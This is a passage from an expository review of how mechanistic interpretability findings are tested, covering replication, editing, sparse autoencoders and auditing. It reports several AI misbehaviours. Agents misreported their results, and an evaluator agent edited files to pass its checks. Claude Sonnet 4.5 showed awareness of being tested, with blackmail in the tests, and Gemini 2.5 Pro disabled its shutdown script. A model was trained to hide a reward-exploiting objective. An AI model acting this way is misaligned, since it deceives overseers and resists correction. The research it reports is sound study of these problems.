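The group dispute ended with one account that incorporated the other two. In other cases, several incompatible explanations may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

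They first tested every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activity. They found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, as distributed alignment search does. They tested only two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and found 159 locations in the network that gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

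When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one.

These totals overstate the disagreement in one respect, since Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, and two circuits as different even if they share most of their connections. Their circuits also had to reproduce only the right output, not the full network's response to damage, so Wang and colleagues' completeness test might have eliminated many of them. XOR is also unusually permissive, since it has only four input combinations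 with which to tell explanations apart.

A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Each also works with the earlier layers left intact, so the full network has at least that many.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably, though explanations whose predictions match on every tested input may differ on new ones. A claim to have found *the* algorithm needs more support. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, and suggest requiring an explanation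 to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Researchers left with several explanations could still report what those explanations have in common.

### Models with known mechanisms

Researchers can also test interpretability methods on models whose mechanisms are already known, such as transformers compiled with Tracr or the InterpBench networks. However, these networks may be unlike those that ordinary training produces. A compiled network contains only what its program needs, without the backup components or leftover memorisation that make trained networks hard to interpret. The InterpBench networks are closer to ordinary ones because they are trained, but it may be less certain that they use the specified circuits, since other circuits have outscored those.

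Most such models also perform artificial tasks. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried to address this in *Sparse Transformer* by training a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each position, which forces neurons to specialise. Given a description of a neuron, another model predicted with 86.6% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. The accuracy was 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, and guessing would give 50%.

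Korznikov and colleagues used the model to compare sparse autoencoders with transcoders, similar networks that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They measured how closely each method's features matched the directions the neurons actually write to, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Transcoders averaged 0.71 and sparse autoencoders 0.47.

The conditions of this comparison favour transcoders, because the MLP layer in this model has almost the same structure as a transcoder, and the researchers gave both methods the correct number of neurons and active units. In principle, the transcoder could have copied the layer, but it only reached 0.71. This is a reason for caution about transcoders trained on ordinary models, where nobody knows the right number of features.

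The answer key is also more limited than Tracr's. It records which neurons are active and what each one adds to the residual stream, but not the algorithm they carry out together. To explain why the model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", Korznikov and colleagues still had to search for a circuit by ablation. They found an 11-neuron circuit that gave "eat" 95% of its original probability. When they removed those neurons, the rest of the model still gave "eat" about a fifth of its original probability.

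## Repeating the work with other choices, data and models

Researchers know in advance which circuit a compiled network contains, but they don't have that knowledge for GPT-2. They can still repeat the work that found a circuit in GPT-2 and see whether the same circuit turns up. People use the word "replication" for at least four different tests, and a finding can easily pass one and fail another. Rerunning the original code tests whether the reported numbers come from the reported procedure. Drawing new prompts tests whether the finding depends on the ones first used. Changing a setting that another competent researcher might have chosen differently tests how much the finding depends on the analyst's choices. Repeating the work on another model tests whether the finding is true of more than one network.

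### New prompts

Automated discovery methods score each connection in a model by its patching effect, average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. The resulting circuit therefore depends partly on the choice of prompts, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to a tenth of the mean, which is precise enough for connections that score far above the cut-off. A connection that scores near the cut-off can still land on either side of it, and a model with tens of thousands of connections may have many of these.

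To see the effect on whole circuits, they made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the original set and allowing repeats, and ran the full search on each. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average over three tasks and three models was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Newly generated prompts gave 0.79 and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80, or just under 90 shared connections.

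That order is odd because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size, so the newly generated prompts should have given a similar figure. Larger fresh datasets would explain the gap. Méloux and colleagues suggest instead that the general mechanism is more stable under changes of wording than the individual connections are under sampling noise. They tentatively propose a bootstrap average of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but the average circuit in their own study falls below that threshold.

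The circuits also varied more in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B than in the much smaller GPT-2 small. Using more prompts might remove some of this instability, but it would not help where a model has several circuits that fit equally well. Bootstrap results don't show whether the instability comes from too few prompts or from multiple circuits.

### New settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the search settings. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven configurations produced circuits of 10 to 33 connections. The most typical circuit had 28 connections and shared only three with the 10-connection circuit. Both gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so this error rate is no basis for choosing between them.

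The figures for the IOI task look worse, with one circuit sharing only one connection with the typical circuit, but they matter less because none of these circuits was a good explanation. They had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a far larger test of this kind. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and a provider might want to include a circuit in that documentation. Mahale asked whether two analysts who studied the same model with the same software, but made different reasonable choices, would file the same statement.

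The method, called multiverse analysis, comes from psychology. Researchers run every combination of defensible choices and look at the spread of conclusions. Mahale applied it to the IOI task in GPT-2 small, varying the method for scoring connections, the replacement for an ablated activation, the way the prompt was corrupted, the measure of a circuit's performance, the threshold that performance had to meet, the form of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, all registered in advance.

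A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement with two parts. One part named the layers that dominated the circuit (early, middle or late), and the other classed its size as sparse, moderate or distributed. The main result is the flip rate, F, which is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose six out of ten analyses give "early layers" and four give "late layers". There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one analysis and then another. Both give "early layers" in 6 × 5 = 30 of them, and both give "late layers" in 4 × 3 = 12. The two analyses therefore agree in 42 of the 90 ways, and F is 1 − 42/90, or 0.53.

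Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a statement. F was 0.732, meaning that about 73% of pairs disagreed. The most common statement, with 41% of the total, was that early layers dominated a distributed circuit. The second most common, with 28%, was that late layers dominated a sparse one. Using the same performance measure throughout, the most influential choice, still left 59% of pairs in disagreement.

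Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits. The table gives the share of pairs that disagreed, with random sets of connections for comparison.

| Statement covers | Pairs compared | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and size | All | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Layers and size | Same size only | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Layers only | Same size only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

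Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones agree with each other more often than the random ones do, so the search does find something. Mahale stresses this too. The random circuits seem more consistent in the top row because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model and always yields the same statement.

The 27.1% averages very different cases. Judging by the number of circuits of each size, almost nine-tenths of the same-size pairs compare either two circuits of 10 connections or two of 10,000. About 45% of the 10-connection pairs disagreed on the full statement, while none of the 10,000-connection pairs did, because all circuits of that size received the same statement. But 10,000 connections is nearly a third of the model, and few people would accept a circuit that large as an explanation. For sizes from 10 to 2,000 connections, the rate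 of disagreement ranged from 34% to 58%.

There are also reasons to think the headline figure is too high. It treats every combination of settings as equally likely, but a careful analyst would reject some after seeing how badly the circuit performed. No circuit met the performance threshold in 52% of the combinations. One performance measure lost 13 of its 3,960 combinations this way and another lost 78%, so the first supplied over half of the remaining results instead of a quarter. The study also covered only one task in one model. When the paper appeared in August 2026, Mahale had registered a smaller repeat on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

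### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Different lists of connections may describe the same mechanism. If a model has redundant routes to an answer, two runs of a discovery method may each keep a different route, even though the model did the same thing both times.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this idea with a copying task. The model reads a string of unrelated words, then the beginning of the same string again, and has to supply the next word. For example, the correct word after "A B C D ... A B C" is "D". The rule is the same whatever the words are. They used four sets of words, ranging from rarer to more common, and a fifth, mixed set. They ran the discovery method ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

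In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from repeated runs on the same band overlapped hardly more than circuits for different bands, with average Jaccard indices of 0.39 and 0.37. A researcher who extracted only one circuit for rare words and one for common words would not have seen this, and might well have reported two specialised mechanisms.

The circuits also worked on each other's sets of words. In the largest model, a circuit was right 88% of the time on its own set and 86% on the others. In all but the smallest model, a circuit built only from connections that appeared in at least three of the five sets performed about as well as the full circuits. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

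A further test is harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five sets and added those they describe as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others, which suggests that the added connections were not specialised. However, in all five models the gain equals the whole gap between the common core and the band's full circuit, and they also report that connections found in only one set contribute almost nothing. The test may therefore have added everything outside the core, including connections that several bands share, which would explain why accuracy also rose on the other bands.

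They also swapped the activation at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the new activation at least 94% of the time. But these figures come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the activation may already contain the answer. If it does, the swap would succeed no matter how the model had worked out the answer.

The best support comes from a control in which the right result was known. The control used small transformers trained either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorised pairing, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these networks, direct ablations confirmed that the copying rule relied on attention heads and the memorised rule on MLP layers. In all six, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The transfer test can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, at least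 when they are this distinct.

Calling this "one mechanism" hides a difference. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92% of prompts with more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of what the others contain. If so, the circuits are more and less complete versions of one mechanism, and the less complete ones cannot fully replace the others.

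Mahale accepts that the most serious objection to the flip rate is that, if all the circuits carry out the same mechanism, F measures only which version each analyst happened to find. Mahale replies using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two independent circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts would agree on 58% by chance, because both would be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts and had a kappa of 0.015. They succeeded on different prompts, so Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

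This reply is weaker than it seems. The average accuracy of Mahale's circuits ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on their size. If accuracy means preferring the correct one of two names, the weakest circuits performed at about chance, so they would disagree with each other whatever mechanism they came from.

The same calculation also weakens some of the evidence on the other side. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models. The circuits were right 88–96% of the time on average, so if their errors were unrelated, they would still agree on about 79–92% of examples. Kappa would probably be close to zero there too. When a circuit is right nine times out of ten, its occasional errors may come from the replacement activations, so a mismatch in errors is poor evidence of a different mechanism.

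A fairer test would take the circuits from Mahale's grid that do the task well and check whether connections found under one setting improve performance under another. Until someone does this, the safest claims are those that hold across repeated runs. In the copying task, most of the known copying mechanism, in which previous token heads feed induction heads, was common to all five sets of words. Of the connections found in only one set, 1–2% appeared in all three runs.

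### Running the code again

Reviewers seldom have time to rerun a project's code, even though this seems like the easiest form of replication. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent, MechEvalAgent, to do it. The agent reads a project's plan, code and report, runs the code and fills in a checklist. A fresh session then tries to redo the experiments without access to the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions.

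The evaluation covered 30 interpretability projects, ten by human researchers and twenty by AI agents. Half of the agents' projects tried to replicate published results, and the other half investigated open questions. Overall, the human projects passed about 79% of the checks and the agents' projects about 75%, but the examples of failure from the two groups are of different kinds.

The agents sometimes drew conclusions that their own results contradicted. One agent trying to replicate the IOI study reported that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference. The negative value means that the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit on average, whereas the circuit in the original study kept 87% of the difference. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training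 data. This failure is a reason to doubt the agent's report, but it is not evidence against the original circuit.

Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation. A third evaluated its circuit on only the first 20 examples and did not report that it had done so. The full dataset gave a better correlation, 0.72 instead of 0.66.

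The examples from human projects mostly concern missing or broken material. A project on removing concepts from language models reported probing experiments and tests against attacks, but its repository had no code for either. A project on how models keep track of people's beliefs included a notebook that wouldn't open. Such gaps stop other people from checking the results, but they don't show that the results are wrong. Six of the ten human projects passed the check for reporting uncertainty, for example with error bars, while none of the twenty agent projects did.

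More than 90% of all the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but redundant code also counted as a failure, and one failure in any of three evaluation runs was enough to fail a check. When code contained an error, the agent had often fixed it in the next block.

MechEvalAgent also makes mistakes. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts found using the same checklist, and it reported 51 that they had not found. The experts had co-written the study, and only one of them examined each project, so there is little independent evidence that all 51 were real. In early trials the agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access. But running the code clearly helped, as agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% without it.

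An agent can also start from the claim alone and design its own test. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave their system of the same name the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, but no access to the papers or their code. Human experts rated its experimental design at 83% and its execution at 92%. These scores don't measure how many of the 16 claims held up.

On the safety papers, the experts gave Mechanist 67% and the general coding agent Claude Code 48%. With scores this low, an agent's failure to reproduce a result would be hard to interpret, because it could easily be due to the agent's mistake. The original researchers' code would help to identify the cause, since someone could find the step at which the two analyses differ.

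### What should carry over to another model

A circuit for GPT-2 small is a list of particular heads, which can't transfer to another model because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect head 9.9 in a second model to do what head 9.9 does in GPT-2 small, even if both models have the same design and training data. Researchers who say that a mechanism generalises must therefore mean something else, and Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five possible meanings. The table applies them to the name mover heads of the IOI circuit.

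| What corresponds | What the claim would say about another model |
|---|---|
| Function | Some of its heads copy the name they attend to |
| Position | These heads are in the last third of its layers |
| Development | They form after a similar amount of training |
| Relation | They take direction from earlier heads that respond to the repeated name |
| Configuration | Their weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

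Trott regards a match in function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The name movers may not meet even this standard in GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that act directly on the output don't attend to the two names. The other matches are optional, but each makes the claim more informative and adds another way it could be wrong.

To try out the scheme, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The study used nine training runs of each model, with different random starting weights. At every model size, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. In larger models they appeared slightly earlier and became more sharply focused. Their position was much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model they usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending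 on the run, and no clear location was common to all sizes.

Trott reports an average correlation of 0.95 between the growth curves of models of different sizes, but any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The curves also rise at nearly the same training step, which is more informative than the correlation. The study looked only at where the heads attend, so it doesn't establish that they have the same function, as Trott acknowledges. The heads are also about the simplest there are, and the models all had the same training data.

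Researchers need to intervene in each model to get evidence about what a component does there. Wang, Fang and colleagues report that ablating one attention head in Pythia-1B cut the model's accuracy at saying what another person believes from 86% to 34%. Its accuracy at saying what is true when that person believes otherwise was still 71%. They also report finding such "belief heads" in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, another model family.

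Finding an important head in a second model is not much of a result, because every model that does a task will have some head that matters most for it. Finding that the two abilities depend on different heads in the second model, as they did in the first, is more informative.

Pooling results from several models can also create patterns that exist in none of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the size of each circuit, as a share of its model, with the proportion of its connections common to all five sets of words. The correlation was 0.96 across all five Pythia models but averaged 0.01 within a single model. It arose only because the models differed from one another on both measures.

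Even if automated methods let researchers analyse each new model from scratch, Trott argues, they would still need a vocabulary for describing how models resemble each other. They would also need to know how much a method's results vary between runs on a single model. If two runs on one model find mostly different connections, a difference between the circuits of two models may come from the method rather than the models.

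## Practical usefulness as evidence

An analysis can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, so researchers can also test an explanation by using it. If they know where a model stores a fact, they should be able to change the fact there. If they know a model's goal, they should be able to predict what it will do next.

Success at a practical task means little without a baseline, the simplest method that might also work. Suppose ablating five features stops a model from giving biased answers. If adding one sentence to the prompt has the same effect, the task was easy, and the success is weak evidence that the features' labels are correct.

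### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle." They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject ("Space Needle") with noise and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" each clean activation restores.

The noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention later carries it to the end of the prompt.

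They tested the idea with the editing method ROME, which treats an MLP layer's output weights W as a memory. The memory turns a key k (the neurons' activations for the subject) into a value. ROME searches for a value v that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris", and then changes the weights to

W_new = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), with u = C⁻¹k

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and using it keeps changes to other memories small.

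ROME did well as an editing tool. In a test on 7,500 false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one essentially every time, and on 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the facts, but it left the true answer more probable for only 40.4% of the prompts about similar subjects.

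Meng and colleagues then tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, as tracing had suggested. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Why the edits did not confirm the location

That comparison averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made it fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J gets right. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

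The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These figures are a little misleading, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left hardly any variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the layer explained much less, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

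Their explanation is that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute, because all layers add to the same residual stream. Many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Makelov and colleagues' later analysis of ROME also suggests that an edit can work without changing a stored fact.

The original claim has a partial defence, because Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. Successful edits throughout the middle layers fit that conjecture, but successful edits at layers 1 and 25 fit it less well. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, and they argue that it shows where information is during a run, which is a different question from where to intervene. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a website that grades well-known claims, comments that "a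 tool can work for the wrong reasons" and rates the evidence on ROME as causally suggestive.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same problem with truthfulness. Earlier researchers had picked 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads because probes on them could tell true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to those heads made the model more truthful. Doing the same to random heads, which looks like a good control, worked much less well.

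Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, instead of calculating one from average activations. Editing the heads chosen by probing now worked about as well as fine-tuning throughout the model, but editing random sets of 16 often did too. When they edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, five worked as well as the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out in the probing. If that sample is representative, about 200 heads in the model could each be identified as the location of truthfulness by this test.

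An edit is therefore evidence for a location only if equally well-optimised edits elsewhere do worse. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) makes a related comparison for AI agents that people have had to correct. It tests whether editing only the parts of a model that an analysis picks out has any advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections. In a Qwen model, the localised edit changed 3.3 million weights instead of 15 million. The agent then needed slightly more human intervention (0.225 against 0.205), but its habit of asking legitimate questions suffered less damage. Results across five model families were mixed. The favourable result could also come from changing fewer weights, and editing the same number of weights in a random place would show whether the location mattered.

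### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

Researchers ran similar tests on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

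The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe could use every number in the activations of Gemma 2 9B, while an SAE probe could use only a few features. The team expected the SAE probe to generalise better because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information.

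The SAEs did help the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Removing these differences may also have helped the ordinary probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods can find such flaws too, and that adding SAE probes to a set of other probes did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall wanting SAEs to win and finding that early gains kept disappearing when they looked harder for a good baseline.

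Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the inference from the Google DeepMind result. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses few concepts need not generalise better than one that uses many. On this view, the experiment tested a guess about classifiers more than it tested SAEs. The team replied that several failed applications together had changed its mind, and that such a large gap still suggested the SAEs had missed the right concept.

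*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader comparison on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. One test was to detect a concept in a text. The other was to steer the model to include the concept in its answers, usually by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

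| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
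| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the poor detection came from bad feature labels. But counting words did about as well, so the concept could largely be detected from the texts' vocabulary. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which shows that a direction can detect a concept very well and still be a poor way to produce it.

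Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic labels account for at least part of the SAEs' poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut those results in *Steering LLMs?*. They used supervision to select and label features, and got close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. This is a large improvement, although LoRA was well behind prompting. Using supervision also gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which was that they find concepts without labelled data.

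### The pragmatic approach

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned these lessons into a general policy. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress on the problem. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first on that task, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

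The team's main example of what goes wrong without practical tests is its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, then found that it couldn't say how much a smaller error mattered. It learned more from the practical tests. It still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

Its main example of success comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

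The implications for the model's mechanism are less certain. Google DeepMind notes that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this happened, but also reports that several other directions removed every spoken sign of test awareness without leading to blackmail, so removing those signs was not enough to produce the effect.

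A proxy task can also test understanding directly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, researchers read the model's reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They predicted that a clearer prompt would stop the behaviour, and it did so every time. The explanation was well tested, but reaching it did not require examining the network's internals.

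### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Finding out what a model is hiding is closer to the original purpose of interpretability. Marks and colleagues (2025) set this task as a blind game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

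Three teams found the model's hidden objective, using SAEs, attempts to trick the model into revealing it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and failed. That team had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered.

Later analysis suggests that the result depended heavily on the data. Marks acknowledges that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good baseline. Google DeepMind notes that the data included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". An auditor of a real model might have no such documents to find. The game is good evidence that people can uncover a planted objective, but weaker evidence that they need SAEs to do it.

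A 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread removes this difficulty and provides the clearest case here of internal evidence adding something. It introduces NLAs, which describe a model's activations in ordinary language. AI agents equipped with NLAs found the root cause of misbehaviour in the model from the auditing game more effectively than the baselines did. The agents had no access to the training data that caused the misbehaviour, and the NLA hadn't been trained on it.

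It is still one model with one planted objective. Anthropic's AuditBench has 56 models, made by combining each hidden behaviour with two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess. Researchers can measure what a tool adds by having an investigating agent work on the same models with and without the tool.

### When usefulness and truth come apart

ROME shows that a method can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Conversely, causal tracing may correctly identify where information is during a run, yet it hardly helps anyone choose a layer to edit. If researchers kept only explanations with an immediate use, they would discard some true ones.

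Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. He compares practical fixes to changing a program's settings until it works again. He argues that someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, and that understanding is more likely to carry over to future models that differ from today's.

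Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback, but he would measure how completely an explanation accounts for the network. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest such measures, which leaves plenty of room for progress. His team has found circuits with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for tasks roughly as complex as IOI, where the known circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each. However, the smaller circuits come from models that the team trained to be sparse. One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand an ordinary model, because of self-repair and heads that work against the right answer. The commenter added that if Gao accepted approximate answers, his programme might not differ much from the pragmatic one.

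The 2026 forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the two standards can't coexist for long. Interpretability methods take more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals, and when researchers judge one against the other, the work that scores well survives, whether or not it explains anything. The post uses NLAs as an example, objecting that no one can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the descriptions can be invented. Success at auditing doesn't answer this objection, because an agent can test several descriptions against the model's behaviour and drop the false ones. The tool can therefore help the agent find the right answer even if many of the descriptions are wrong.

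## How papers and posts word their claims

Readers usually remember a finding as a sentence rather than a score or a heat map, and that sentence can be much stronger than the evidence. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a guide on the website Mechanistic Validity, describes how this happens. Researchers find components that affect an output, name them after what they appear to do, and soon write that the model "computes" something through them.

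### From a measurement to a story

An ablation can show that head 9.9 belongs in the IOI circuit, but not that it is a name mover. The evidence for that label comes from separate copying tests that Wang and colleagues ran on IOI sentences.

The label "negative name mover" describes how head 10.7 lowers the score of the right name in the same sentences. McDougall and colleagues later studied this head beyond the IOI task and called its main role copy suppression, which means lowering the score of an earlier word that the model is about to repeat. In the texts they tested, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's impact. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* objects that "main role" downplays the other 23.1%. That objection seems too strict, since a main role can have exceptions, but readers need the number as well as the phrase.

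Saying that a circuit "computes" a result, rather than "affects" it, adds a claim about the procedure the circuit uses. The Docstring circuit completes Python documentation with the name of a function's next argument. Researchers have described this as "variable binding", meaning that the circuit links each name to its role. Mechanistic Validity points out that no one has ruled out a simpler procedure, copying whatever name is in the right position. Both procedures give the same answer on ordinary prompts, and an ablation that ruins the answer is compatible with either.

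The wording can also imply a claim about the whole model when only certain prompts were tested. The full title of Wang and colleagues' paper refers to "a circuit" for one task in one model. Later authors usually write "the IOI circuit", which suggests that there is only one. A summary such as "GPT-2 finds the indirect object by removing repeated names" also omits the 15 templates used to generate the prompts.

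### "World model" in Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data did not include the board or the rules. The researchers trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes misclassified less than 2% of squares, and linear probes more than 20%. When they changed the activations so that a probe read a different board, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal on that board.

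Nanda's 2023 post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* showed that earlier linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories. The model represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes trained on player and opponent labels worked well, and changing the model's activations along a square's direction could change the predicted moves.

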